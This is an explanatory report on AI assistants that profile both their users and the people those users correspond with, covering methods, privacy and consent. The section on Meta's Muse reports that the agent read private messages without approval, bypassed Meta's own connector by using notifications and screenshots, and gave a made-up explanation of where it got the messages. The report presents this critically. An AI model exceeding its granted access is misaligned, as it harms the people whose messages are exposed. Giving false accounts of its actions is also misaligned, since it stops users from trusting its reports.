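# AI assistants that profile both the user and the people they talk to: methods, privacy and consent

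## What it means to profile both people in a conversation

Some AI assistants help a person decide what to say to somebody else. They draft email replies, suggest lines for text messages, or show topics on a pair of glasses while two people are talking. Current ones run on large language models, programs that learn from a great deal of text and write by predicting what comes next. Such a model can write a polite message to anyone, but to write one that suits two particular people, it needs information about them. The obvious source is what they have already said to each other. An assistant that takes information from both sides of a conversation ends up with a profile of the person who installed it and of the other person, who may never have heard of it.

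### Ana, Ben and Carla

Suppose Ana uses an assistant and Ben does not. Ben has written to her: "Can't do lunch this month, I'm fasting", "No wine for me, still on the new tablets", and "My sister Carla is out of hospital". Ana now wants help inviting him to dinner.

Ana is the *user*, the person who runs the assistant and receives its suggestions. Ben is the *partner*, the other person in the conversation. A partner can be a friend, colleague, stranger or spouse, and doesn't have to use the assistant or know that it exists. Carla is a *mentioned person*. She takes no part in the conversation, but Ben talks about her in it, so Ana's messages now include a fact about Carla's health.

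A *persona* is a short description of someone's interests, background, habits and way of communicating. A *persona cue* is a passage from which a reader can infer part of a persona. Ben turned down lunch in one message and wine in another. Both messages are persona cues, and they are implicit because he did not set out to describe himself.

A *profile* is the stored set of persona statements that an assistant has inferred about one identified person. Ben's might contain "is fasting this month" and "takes new tablets, avoids alcohol". The assistant keeps profiles and past conversations between sessions in its *memory*, a store outside the model, so someone can correct or delete a line without retraining the model. A *suggestion* is a draft reply, topic or piece of advice that the assistant gives Ana for her conversation with Ben.

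An assistant has to guess when it turns a cue into a profile entry. "I'm fasting" could refer to a religious fast, a diet or a doctor's instruction. Ben wrote that he was "still" on the tablets, which suggests that he expects to come off them, but a profile that records "Ben doesn't drink" leaves that out.

### Three designs

Assistants of this kind differ mainly in how much of Ben they take in.

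1. A *style-only assistant* learns how Ana writes, from messages she has sent, and applies that style to whatever she asks it to write.
2. A *thread-reading assistant* does the same and also reads the conversation that Ana has open.
3. A *partner-profiling assistant* does both, and in addition keeps a lasting profile of Ben, which it updates as he writes and consults the next time Ana wants to say something to him.

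For the dinner invitation, the style-only assistant has only Ana's turns of phrase and her instruction. It may write a warm note in her voice that promises Ben a bottle of red wine. The thread-reading assistant has whatever Ben wrote in the open thread. If all three messages are there, it can leave out the wine, suggest a time after dark in case he fasts by day, and ask after Carla. If he sent them in separate threads over several weeks and Ana has only the latest one open, the assistant can't take the fast or the tablets into account. The partner-profiling assistant has all three facts, provided it extracted them correctly, however long ago Ben mentioned them. It may still have them next spring, when the fast is over and the tablets are perhaps finished. It may also store a statement about Carla's stay in hospital, under Ben's name or hers.

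The designs also differ in who supplies the information. *Personalised AI*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, considers assistants that imitate a user's writing style to answer email, and describes the personal information they process as "usually provided by the user". That is about right for an assistant that only imitates style, although Ana's sent mail can also reveal Ben's information, as when she replies "sorry to hear about the tablets". Once the assistant reads the thread, Ben provides much of the information himself, without having chosen to give it to an assistant.

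The boundary between reading a thread and keeping a profile is less sharp than the list makes it look. An assistant can search Ana's whole archive while drafting and find the message about the tablets without ever having written a statement about Ben. For a single invitation, the outcome could be identical. But a stored statement can outlast the message it came from and go out of date without anyone checking it, and a mistake in it can affect every later suggestion.

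### Email, text messages and glasses

Email is the setting with the widest reach, since Gmail alone has 3 billion users. Google's January 2026 announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, introduced Suggested Replies, which use the conversation as context and imitate how the user writes. In the announcement's example, an aunt asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. Suggested Replies use the thread-reading design with some archive search added. According to Google's help page, personalised replies also draw on details in the user's emails, such as flight times and hotel booking codes, and the user can open a list of the emails behind a suggestion but cannot edit that list. Google announced Suggested Replies as free for everyone, but the help page restricts the personalised version to eligible Workspace and Google AI plans.

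Gmail's Help me write, in its non-personalised form, drafts an email from a prompt without trying to sound like the user. In November, Google began extending it to all adults with a work or school account, switched on by default (Google, 2026). AI Inbox, which Google gave to trusted testers in January, comes closer to profiling the people a user corresponds with. It identifies those who matter most to the user, and Google says its signals include relationships it can infer from message content. A label such as "close family" is a thin profile, but if the system keeps it, the system has stored a conclusion about someone other than the user.

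A ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages can search old texts and draft replies once the owner of the Mac approves. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reported that nobody else in those threads has to approve anything.

Live conversation needs a different device, such as augmented-reality (AR) glasses, which lay text over what the wearer sees so that a suggestion can arrive while the partner is still there. The Conversate feature on the Even G2 glasses transcribes a conversation in real time and shows what the maker, Even Realities, calls AI Cues. The company says these include background information about people and suggested answers, and that only the wearer can see them. The app saves the transcript afterwards. A beta version called Pro Mode also uses stored information about the wearer, so the lasting profile in this product is the user's. However, the wearer can load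 a note of up to 5,000 characters before a conversation, so Ana could write a partner profile of Ben by hand, using what she remembers about him.

*SocialMind* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a research system for AR glasses, extracts implicit persona cues about both speakers in a conversation and stores them by identity.

### Scanning messages before language models

Email software scanned people's incoming messages long before it could write good replies. When Google released Gmail to its first testers on 1 April 2004, the free service scanned incoming messages for keywords to choose advertisements. Users could not opt out, according to the chronology in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Google's New Email Service, Gmail, Under Fire for Privacy Concerns* (2004). Five days after the launch, 31 organisations and advocates asked Google to suspend Gmail.

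The World Privacy Forum's *Open Letter to Google Regarding Its Proposed Gmail Service* (2004) disputed Google's defence that a computer did the scanning and no human read the mail. The signatories thought this made matters no better, and possibly worse, because a computer has more storage and memory than a human eavesdropper and is better at connecting one thing with another. They also rejected the comparison with spam filters, arguing that a filter removes something unwanted from the mail, whereas Gmail inserted something new from a third party.

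Another complaint was that people who wrote to Gmail users from other services had not accepted Google's terms, as Gmail users had. Three of the groups raised this in a letter to California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, in May 2004. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's summary, they pointed out that state law required the consent of all parties and that senders had given no express permission. Lockyer replied in June that the rights of non-subscribers were among his particular concerns, but that he did not have enough information to decide whether Gmail broke the law.

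A year later, Chris Hoofnagle of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, put the objection most plainly in testimony to a California Senate committee. In *Privacy Risks of E-mail Scanning* (Hoofnagle, 2005), he said that non-subscribers who wrote to Gmail users "have not consented to the surveillance" and might not know that software was analysing their words or that someone might be compiling a profile. Much of what he listed the system as examining described the sender: name, address, location, the body of the message and any attached files.

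He also conceded that extracting content for advertising and filtering spam are technically the same kind of operation, and that the difference between them is legal. If that is right, the objection has to rest on the purpose of the processing and on what the company keeps, since almost nobody minds when a machine checks Ben's message for viruses. On what the company keeps, the critics in 2005 were partly objecting to what Google might do later. Hoofnagle acknowledged that Google said it did not record the concepts it extracted from emails, but he worried that it could start to. A partner-profiling assistant records such concepts as its ordinary function.

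In April 2004 California State Senator Liz Figueroa proposed a bill, SB 1822, that would have required email providers to get consent from both the sender and the recipient of a message before using its content for purposes such as placing advertisements. Figueroa warned that companies could otherwise "use our e-mails to create profiles on us". Google opposed that version, as CRN's *Calif. Senate OKs E-Mail Scanning Limits* reported, but became neutral after amendments. By 3 May the bill no longer required consent. The Senate passed the amended bill by 24 votes to 8, but the Assembly, according to the legislative record in Plural Policy's *SB 1822* (2004), returned it in November without further action.

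Twelve years after Gmail's launch, Google's engineers described a different use for incoming mail. They had found that about a quarter of email replies ran to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer, and wondered whether software could offer replies of that length at a single tap. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, set out the system that resulted. A small neural network first decides whether a message is likely to get a short answer at all. If it is, a larger network searches for the response

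$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R} P(r \mid o)$$

where $o$ is the incoming message, $R$ is a fixed set of acceptable responses, and $P(r \mid o)$ is the probability that the network gives to response $r$ once it has processed $o$. The engineers built $R$ in advance from sentences that occurred very often across many users' mail, with the identities stripped out. A last step picks a few high-scoring responses that differ in meaning, so that the user does not have to choose between three ways of saying yes. By 2016 the system assisted with 10% of all replies that people sent from the mobile version of Inbox, a Google email app.

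Nothing to the right of the bar in that formula identifies either person, so Ana and a stranger would get the same suggestions for the same email. The engineers therefore had to keep some common replies out of $R$. Kannan and colleagues give the example of "thanks hon!", which people do send but which would jar in many situations. It would be fine between spouses, but a system with no information about the relationship has to exclude it for everybody. That loss is a fair part of the argument for profiles. Later designs put more to the right of the bar: samples of Ana's writing, then the rest of the thread, then a stored profile of Ben. They also remove $R$, because a language model composes its own sentences.

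Soon afterwards, *As G Suite gains traction in the enterprise* (Greene, 2017) announced that later that year Google would stop scanning consumer Gmail to personalise advertisements. When Smart Reply reached the web version of Gmail in 2018, *Useful or creepy?* (Anderson, 2018) reported that Google still scanned messages to catch junk and phishing, and now also to suggest replies. The analysis could include past conversations, so someone who usually typed "Thanks!" would probably see the exclamation mark in the suggestion, a very small piece of their persona. Google had dropped the purpose that provoked the protests of 2004, but the people who wrote to Gmail users were in much the same position as before.

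Research systems also stored profiles of conversation partners before language models. SocioGlass, an earlier system that Yang and colleagues describe, used face recognition on smart glasses to find the person in view in a database of biographies, then displayed that person's background and interests. It did not use what the two people were saying.

To build an assistant that remembers Ben's tablets, a developer has to collect the messages and work out who said what, extract the persona cues and keep the profiles up to date, use both profiles to write suggestions, and test whether the profiles are accurate and improve the suggestions. The next sections cover these steps in order. Later sections cover what Ben's messages reveal about him, when helpful tailoring becomes manipulation, how to keep his news and Carla's out of Ana's conversations with other people, what the law requires when he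 has not agreed (including the court cases over Gmail), and how to inform him and let him refuse. The last section assesses what the evidence supports.

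## Collecting the messages and working out who said what

Ben's messages are already on Ana's phone and laptop because he sent them to her. Ana can give an assistant access to them in several ways. These differ considerably in how much they expose at once and whose computers handle the text, but Ben would notice little difference between them.

| Route | Who gives permission | What the partner sees | Where the processing happens |
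|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted text or a screenshot | The user, each time | Nothing | Usually the chatbot company's servers |
| Connected mailbox | The user, once, in settings | Nothing | The servers of the email provider or the assistant's maker |
| Message database on a computer | The user, in the computer's settings | Nothing | Search on the computer; the rest depends on the product |
| Notifications and screen contents | The user, during setup | Nothing | For Meta's agent Muse, a virtual machine in Meta's cloud |
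| Microphone and camera | The wearer | The glasses, but not the text on them | Partly on the glasses, partly on a server |

### Pasted text and connected mailboxes

When Ana pastes text into the assistant, she chooses every passage and knows exactly what she is sharing. But she has to know which passage matters. If she remembers the message about the tablets well enough to paste it, she has little need for an assistant to warn her about the wine. As Sataua points out, people could always screenshot or forward a private text. The newer connections make it easier for software to search across conversations.

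Gmail users don't have to paste in their messages to get Suggested Replies, because Google already stores their mail. The feature works only while the account's "smart features" setting is on, according to Google. Google's general assistant, Gemini, can also read mail. In November 2025, Google announced that Gemini's Deep Research tool could connect to Gmail, Drive and Chat. Users must first give permission, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which was responding to a popular Instagram post claiming that Google had just given its AI every email in people's accounts.

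If Ana uses Gmail, Google already stores the emails Ben sends her, so Gemini puts them to a new use without passing them to another company. Connecting the same mailbox to another firm's assistant does pass them on. Fast Company Middle East reported that people who connect their email to Muse choose whether it may only read messages or also send them. The read-only setting prevents Muse from sending emails Ana didn't write, but what matters for Ben is the reading, which both settings allow.

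Apple's own assistant can access apps more easily than any of these. On the 2026 version of macOS, Siri and Apple Intelligence have access to an app unless the user excludes it (Heer, 2026, *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*).

### The ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI announced the plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac owner's texts. It covers iMessage, SMS and RCS (the newer standard that is replacing SMS), so it can search Ben's messages whether he has an iPhone or an Android phone. It can also summarise group chats, analyse conversations, and draft and send replies. One prompt that OpenAI suggests, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026), finds birthdays in the user's messages and adds them to a calendar, and most of those birthdays will belong to other people.

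Ana has to install the plugin and then change several macOS settings, the most important of which is Full Disk Access. A Mac keeps its message history in one database file, and macOS blocks access to it without this permission, according to the documentation for macos-messages, a separate tool that reads the same file. Apple defines Full Disk Access as letting an app read all files on the Mac, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari and from Time Machine backups. Ana can't limit the permission to one thread, so she has to give access to all these files even if she only wants ChatGPT to find a single text about tablets.

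The plugin also needs Accessibility and AppleScript, which allow one program to operate another. Outlook Business reported that it needs permission to see contact names too. The names matter for profiling because without them the software may be able to link a message only to a phone number.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT opens Messages only when the user specifically requests information from it, so switching the plugin on does not start any reading. It also says that ChatGPT does not build an index, a stored catalogue of the whole message history that would make later searches faster. If so, the plugin searches the messages without keeping a profile of Ben. But an answer such as "Ben is taking new tablets" is itself a record about him, and it may last as long as the chat that contains it.

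The published accounts of what leaves the Mac differ slightly. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* relays a company statement that message content stays on the user's computer and that OpenAI does not save it to its servers, although users can choose to save conversation data to the cloud. The law firm Holland & Hart summarises OpenAI as saying that the processing is also local by default. A Mac can search a file by itself, but it is less clear where the reply is written, because ChatGPT's models normally run in data centres and a model cannot summarise text it has not received. I think these statements most likely mean that the Mac does the search and sends the matching passages to a server that does not keep them. If so, Ben's words would leave Ana's machine even though OpenAI did not store them.

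Before ChatGPT sends a message, it shows the text and recipients and asks for approval. Ana can turn this off for a particular chat by choosing to always allow sending, but iClarified (2026) reported that OpenAI warns this removes the last review. Ben could then be replying to messages that Ana has never read.

### What end-to-end encryption covers

An assistant can collect Ben's messages from Ana's device without breaking their encryption. With end-to-end encryption, Ben's phone scrambles each message so that only Ana's devices can unscramble it. Neither the phone network nor the company that runs the messaging service can read it. When the message arrives, the Messages app turns it back into ordinary text so that Ana can read it. Any program that has her permission to open the message database or view her screen gets the same text.

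Sataua interviewed two security specialists about the plugin. Paul Walsh compared it to spyware and thought that a system that reads messages after decryption defeats the point of encrypting them. Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout found "spyware" a little too strong, because spyware works without the user's permission and this feature is off until the user turns it on. But he also thought that people who grant access lose many of the benefits of encryption.

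Even before AI assistants, Ben's protection depended on Ana's choices. Heer points out that iCloud device backups include the user's Messages history in a form that Apple can decrypt, unless the user has turned on Advanced Data Protection. Ben can turn it on for his own backups but not for Ana's, which include his messages to her.

### The reports about Muse

Meta launched Muse in September 2026 as a personal agent, a program that carries out tasks such as answering emails and booking appointments. Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds the agent and the user's data. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described the machine as private to each person but running on Meta's infrastructure. By default, Meta can use people's queries to its models, though users can opt out. Meta also planned a version, due before the end of the year, whose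 contents it could not see.

Within weeks, Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read his texts without permission. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, Aten had been discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host when Muse sent a notification suggesting the conversation would make a good column. Muse also flagged a message from his editor. Aten remembered explicitly refusing access to his messages. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) went further, alleging that Muse was uploading past and present messages to its cloud even when users had told it not to.

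Meta's head of communications, Andy Stone, said the company did not believe Muse had acted without the user's consent. According to the explanation Heer relays, Muse can read the Messages database only if the user has granted Full Disk Access and turned on a "Messages Connector". Aten replied that he had declined the connector and later found it enabled. Heer found the order of events confusing because a follow-up column seems to imply that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off again.

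In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026), a software developer, describes testing whether an app like Muse could read the Messages database without Full Disk Access. He added test code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs outside the sandbox Apple usually confines apps to, and the code could not open the database. When he tried going through another program that already had the permission, macOS displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Reece also observed that Muse's first explanation of how it got the messages was made up, so asking an assistant where it learned something is a poor way to find out.

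Reece's test covers only the database file. Two months later, the Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) described ways to read messages without that file. Reuters had seen more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about unwanted behaviour. Muse had reminded one employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and she wrote that she had not given it access to other apps. Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, to reproduce the access by asking Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from push notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots together with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed Meta's own connector tool and relied on permissions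 from its initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone, which Constantin (2026) also reported in *An extreme privacy violation*.

Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said that Muse accesses other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, quotes the company as saying that Mac users allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. Meta said that Android users have to opt in to notification access. One of its employees had written that this permission was on by default, but employees use different versions of Muse from the public, so both statements could be true.

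The Reuters tests show what Muse could do in November when someone asked it to, but not what happened on Aten's laptop in September. In the cases with real messages, people most likely gave a permission during setup without realising how much it covered. The name "screen recording" doesn't make it obvious that the assistant may read Ben's texts whenever they are on the screen. A consent screen that mentioned conversations as well as the technical tool would at least show Ana what she was agreeing to.

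Apple responded in October by announcing tighter control of Full Disk Access. In a statement that Heer reproduces, the company acknowledged that such access to communication apps can also compromise the privacy of the people on the other end. In November, a test version of macOS split some of the broad permissions and let users require an app to ask each time, according to *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). An indicator now appears on Ana's Mac when one app controls another at system level. The changes apply only to new requests, so permissions she granted earlier remain valid.

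### Microphones, cameras and on-device processing

Smart glasses have to capture the conversation as it happens. SocialMind, the research system for AR glasses, divides the work between the glasses and a server. Small models on the glasses turn video into short descriptions of the partner's expression, gestures and distance. Yang and colleagues cite bandwidth, delay and privacy as reasons for not uploading the raw recordings. The system then sends the descriptions and the conversation to a large language model.

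Processing on the device reduces the number of outsiders who could see Ben's face, but it doesn't stop the assistant from profiling him. Glasses that never connected to the internet could still keep a complete profile of Ben for Ana to use. A maker who says that data "stays on the device" has therefore addressed companies' access to the data but not Ana's.

### Who said it

Attributing messages in a database takes almost no work, because every message arrives with a sender's number or address. But the sender may not have written everything in the message. If Ben forwards a text in which Carla writes "I've gone vegetarian", a program that looks only at the sender will wrongly record that Ben is vegetarian. Email replies often include the earlier message, so a program that treats Ana's whole reply to Ben as her own writing will attribute his sentences to her.

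Speech has no sender field. SocialMind first has to separate the wearer's voice from everyone else's. Yang and colleagues rejected voice fingerprints, which people have to register and which a recording or a synthetic voice can fool. They also rejected going by loudness, because rooms are noisy and people do not speak at a constant volume. They used a vibration sensor on the glasses instead. The system measures the energy $E$ of the vibration signal between 3 and 10 Hz and applies a simple rule:

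$$\text{speaker} = \begin{cases} \text{user} & \text{if } E > \theta \\ \text{someone else} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers set the threshold $\theta$ to 1.1 after trying a range of values. The glasses send the signal to the server every 300 milliseconds. The 3 to 10 Hz band is far below the pitch of a human voice, so the sensor presumably picks up the wearer's head and jaw movements more than sound. Ben's speech barely moves Ana's glasses, so the two speakers are easy to tell apart in the recording the researchers show.

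If the threshold is too high, the system attributes Ana's quieter remarks to Ben, and if it is too low, it attributes some of Ben's remarks to Ana. Meals would be a good test because Ana's jaw moves while Ben is talking. The rule also labels speech only as Ana's or someone else's. When Ben is the only partner, "someone else" must be him, but if Carla joins them for dinner, the vibration signal cannot distinguish her from her brother Ben.

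SocialMind identifies the wearer's conversation partner by comparing their face, on the glasses themselves, with faces from earlier encounters. If Ana is wearing the glasses and the system recognizes Ben, it loads his entry from its persona database along with hers. If it finds no match, it uses only Ana's. A false match would give Ana suggestions based on Ben's entry while she talked to a stranger.

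Suppose Ben says at the table, "No wine for me, still on the new tablets", and the system takes the speaker to be Ana. It wrongly adds "takes new tablets, avoids alcohol" to her profile and leaves it out of Ben's. The next time Ana asks for a gift idea for Ben, the assistant may suggest a bottle of red wine. When a colleague invites her for a drink, it may draft a refusal that says she is on medication. Ana would probably catch the second mistake, because she knows what she takes, but she is less likely to notice that something is missing from Ben's profile.

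Small error rates add up as a system stores more persona cues over time. If it attributes a share $e$ of these cues to the wrong speaker, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake among $n$ cues is $1-(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 5% and twenty cues, this chance is about 64%.

### Who was meant

The assistant sometimes needs to know who is being addressed as well as who is speaking. If Ana asks, "Are you still on those tablets?" when Ben and Carla are both at the table, the persona cue is about whoever she is asking. The assistant has to work out who that is before it can record the tablets in a profile.

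Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, tested how well language models judge whether a speaker is addressing an AI agent, and so whether to answer or stay silent. They built 40 simulated conversations, each between two invented people who share a virtual room with the agent. The model had to make this decision at each of 1,200 turns. In the conditions that used names, the text already identified the speaker, so the results measure mistakes about the addressee, not how often a system confuses one voice with another.

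When the wording made the addressee clear, two of the three models were right on 99.5% and 98.6% of turns. The third, Nemotron 3, also answered 61.9% of the remarks that clearly addressed the other person. The researchers wrote another 320 turns in which the wording alone did not make the addressee clear. On those where the speaker faced the addressee, Qwen 3.6 scored 56.0% without information about where people were facing, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding one line of text about distance and direction raised its score to 99.5%.

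The same line lowered accuracy when the speaker faced one party and addressed the other, from 55.0% to 9.2% for Qwen and from 62.5% to 11.7% for Mistral Small 3.2. Instead of guessing, the models now mostly treated whoever the speaker faced as the addressee.

The researchers chose these fairly small models to fit on a single graphics card, and the strongest current ones may weigh the cues better. But a larger model has no advantage when the words really are ambiguous. Real rooms are also harder than virtual ones, because the system has to estimate from video where people are looking. Al-Ratrout and colleagues cite an earlier test on recordings of three-person conversations in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, identified the addressee 80.9% of the time, compared with 80.6% for always giving the most common answer. When the testers added gaze estimates from the video, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped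 to 75.2%. It is unclear whether the estimates were poor or the model used them badly.

An assistant in smart glasses would often encounter people who look at one person while talking to another. For example, Ana may well look at Ben, who is holding out a bottle of wine, while she asks Carla whether Carla is allowed to drink yet after being in hospital. An assistant that relies on where Ana is facing would treat the question as being about Ben and add Carla's recovery to his profile.

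## Extracting persona cues and keeping the profiles up to date

Once an assistant has attributed messages to Ben, it has to turn them into profile entries. A language model reads the messages and writes short statements about the people in them. The system then files each statement and decides what to do with older ones on the same subject. Published systems follow much the same order but differ more in how much they record about each statement's source, which affects whether anyone can later correct a mistake.

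### From a message to a profile entry

The steps below come from several systems, none of which uses all of them.

```
for each new passage:
    if it implies nothing useful about a person, skip it
    for each statement the model draws from it:
        attach evidence: the passage, its sender and its date
        attach confidence: stated or inferred, and how sure
        attach an end date, if the passage implies one
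        assign the statement to the person it is about
        find that person's stored statements on the same subject
        if there are none:              add the statement
        if one means the same:          merge them, keep both passages
        if one is out of date:          replace it, keep the old version
        if it is unclear which is true: keep both, mark the conflict
```

Suppose Ben sent his three messages in November. The procedure might produce these entries:

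| Passage | Entry | About | Basis | Confidence | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can't do lunch this month, I'm fasting" | Is fasting in November | Ben | Stated | High | 30 November |
| Same | The fast is religious | Ben | Inferred | Low | 30 November |
| "No wine for me, still on the new tablets" | Is taking new tablets | Ben | Stated | High | Unknown |
| Same | Avoids alcohol because of the tablets | Ben | Inferred | Medium | When he stops taking them |
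| "My sister Carla is out of hospital" | Has a sister called Carla | Ben | Stated | High | None |
| Same | Has left hospital | Carla | Stated by Ben | High | Unknown |
| Same | Was seriously ill | Carla | Inferred | Low | Unknown |

Even the first entry goes slightly beyond what Ben wrote. He said he was fasting and ruled out lunch for the month, but he didn't say the fast would last all month. The inference about alcohol goes further, because he turned down only wine, but Ana needs it for a dinner invitation. She doesn't need the guesses about Ben's religion and how ill Carla was, which are also sensitive. A cautious assistant would discard both rather than store them in a profile.

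Ben's replies often make sense only alongside the message they answer. If Ana asks "Red or white?" and he writes "Neither, sadly", his message alone contains nothing about wine. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes VoxPolyMem, a system that builds profiles from spoken group conversations. To provide that context, the system gives the model the current turn and up to three earlier ones.

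The model then has to write statements that will still make sense months later without the conversation. *HERO* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, prompts the model to sort them into one-time events, temporary states and stable traits. Each statement must contain one piece of information and use names instead of pronouns. The prompt's examples of stable traits include "User prefers spicy food" and "Tom is a software engineer", so a memory built for one user also collects facts about Tom. The same prompt forbids phrases such as "User said that". This shortens the entries but removes useful information, since "Carla has left hospital" no longer shows that Ben was the source.

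*Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) uses a more careful prompt, which requires the model to keep the speaker's exact words, convert relative times into dates, list the turns that support each entry, and label the entry "certain" or "speculative". Converting "this month" to November lets the assistant infer in January that the fast is probably over. The certainty label is less dependable because it comes from the same model that may have misread the message.

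Requiring more evidence is another way to limit guesswork. *TiMem* (2026) produces a separate profile of each participant in a conversation, and its prompt requires at least three examples for every trait. It also tells the model to describe behaviour, such as consulting two or three people before each decision, instead of calling someone cautious. Under that rule, one refused glass of wine would not be enough to call Ben "health-conscious". But requiring three examples would be too strict for the tablets, since a single mention of them should be enough to keep wine off Ana's gift list.

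### Whose fact it is

Ben supplied the news about the hospital, but it concerns Carla. *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by giving each entry a *source*, the person who provided the information, and an *owner*, the person it is about. In the paper's example, "Alice believes that Bob has agreed" has Alice as its source and Bob as its owner. When Ben writes about his tablets, he is both source and owner. For the hospital news, the source is Ben and the owner is Carla, so a correction from Carla could reasonably override it.

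Models often struggle to tell whose preferences a message expresses. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI models on simulated chatbot histories that included messages written by other people. On average, the models identified the user's own preferences correctly 42.1% of the time, but were right only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell someone else's preferences from the user's. Newer models may well do better, but the test is close to Ana's situation because people often paste a friend's message into a chatbot and ask for help answering it.

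A system can also look accurate overall while doing badly on the people who come up least. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model to write the entries, and built a penalty for this into its training. The part of the training score that measures the entries is

$$\Phi = 0.8 \cdot \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} F_p + 0.2 \cdot \min_{p \in P} F_p$$

where $P$ is the set of owners and $F_p$ measures how well the entries about owner $p$ match the correct ones. The first term is the average over all owners, and the second adds weight to whoever has the worst entries. If the model scores 0.9 for Ana, 0.9 for Ben and 0.3 for Carla, the average is 0.7 but $\Phi$ is only 0.62.

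At each update, the model chooses whether to add an entry, change an existing one or do nothing, and ordinary code checks that the choice is valid. To change an entry, the system writes a new version and links it to the old one instead of overwriting it. It also keeps the original messages separately, so it can answer both "Is Ben taking tablets?" and "Was he taking them in November?"

Some updates should also change other entries. When Ben finishes the tablets, the entry "avoids alcohol because of the tablets" loses its basis, even if he never mentions alcohol. The assistant can find that entry only if it recorded what the inference was based on.

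### SocialMind's persona database

Before language models could infer personas from a prompt, researchers trained separate models to do it. *Learning to Predict Persona Information for Dialogue Personalization without Explicit Persona Description* (Wangchunshu Zhou, Qifei Li and Chenle Li, 2021) describes one trained on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which paid participants each played a character described in a few sentences. Those descriptions gave the model correct personas to learn from. It predicted a persona for each speaker. Using the chatbot's own predicted persona made its replies more consistent, and using the other speaker's made them more engaging. Ana's messages don't come with written personas, but a general language model doesn't need them.

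After each face-to-face conversation, SocialMind uses a language model to list persona cues about the wearer and the partner from the transcript, then files them by identity. Yang and colleagues had surveyed 60 people about what they would want from such an assistant. Of these, 70% wanted information about the other person's interests and background, and just over half wanted information about their own. The researchers say the system does not use face recognition to look people up on social networks, so what it stores about the partner comes from their conversations with the wearer.

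SocialMind builds the profiles in advance because live conversation contains no query to search with. A chatbot user might ask, "What can't Ben drink?", and software can then look for stored text with a similar meaning, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. At dinner, Ben is more likely to say, "So, how was your week?" A search based on that sentence would probably miss the entry "takes new tablets", so SocialMind loads all of Ben's stored cues once it recognises him. There is also no time to reread old conversations while Ben waits for an answer, because the language model already took 2.8 seconds on average to produce a suggestion.

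Loading everything works while the lists are short. After several years of friendship, the assistant would again need a way to choose which of Ben's entries matter tonight.

If SocialMind has no profile of a partner, it stores all the new cues. For Ana and for partners who already have profiles, a language model compares each new cue with the stored ones. SocialMind then adds cues that have no match, merges similar cues, and replaces old cues that new ones contradict.

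Yang and colleagues give an example in which two people discuss pets and films. The partner mentions loving animals and having two dogs. The extracted persona says that the partner has two dogs and enjoys "taking my dogs for walks, playing fetch, and cuddling with them", but no one mentions walks, fetch or cuddling in the published excerpt. The database entry doesn't show whether the partner mentioned them in a part of the conversation that the researchers left out, or whether the model filled in what dog owners usually enjoy.

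This is because Yang and colleagues instruct the model to output only the persona cues, one per line, and to summarise across all the conversations together. They don't ask for dates, source passages or confidence. This can make details inaccurate. In the same example, the user said that they liked many kinds of films and named *The Simpsons*, *Game of Thrones* and *The Lord of the Rings*, and the profile lists all three as favourite television shows. The partner's profile says that they "recently" watched *The Batman*, which will no longer be true in a year, even if nobody contradicts it.

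These mistakes are harmless in small talk about films, but the lack of evidence matters more with Ben's tablets. If he jokes over dinner that he could murder a bottle of red, the model may treat this as a contradiction and delete the warning about alcohol. A system that kept the source passages could compare the joke with "No wine for me, still on the new tablets" and recognise the joke as weaker evidence. The same rule leaves the fast in his profile until he says something that contradicts it.

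This design files cues under the wearer and the people the wearer talks to, so it has no obvious place for Carla. Her hospital stay would most likely end up in Ben's entry, where it could look like a fact about him.

VoxPolyMem keeps a profile for everyone who takes part in a conversation. Each profile contains the person's name and nicknames, background, preferences and voiceprints, which are numerical descriptions of how the person sounds. Facts and profiles link back to the turns they came from, so a reader could check them against what was said. But the voiceprints could also be used to recognise the person in other recordings.

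### Other ways to store and revise a persona

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 revise profiles more carefully. Most were built for one person talking to a chatbot, so they profile only the user. To use one for Ben, a developer would have to run a separate copy on his messages and keep facts about Ana and Carla out of it.

#### IRIS: revise when a prediction fails

*Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (Wu, 2026) describes IRIS, which stores a list of observations about the user and a paragraph summarizing them. The summary might be that the user likes short answers and works with Python. IRIS also adds the user's two most recent messages word for word.

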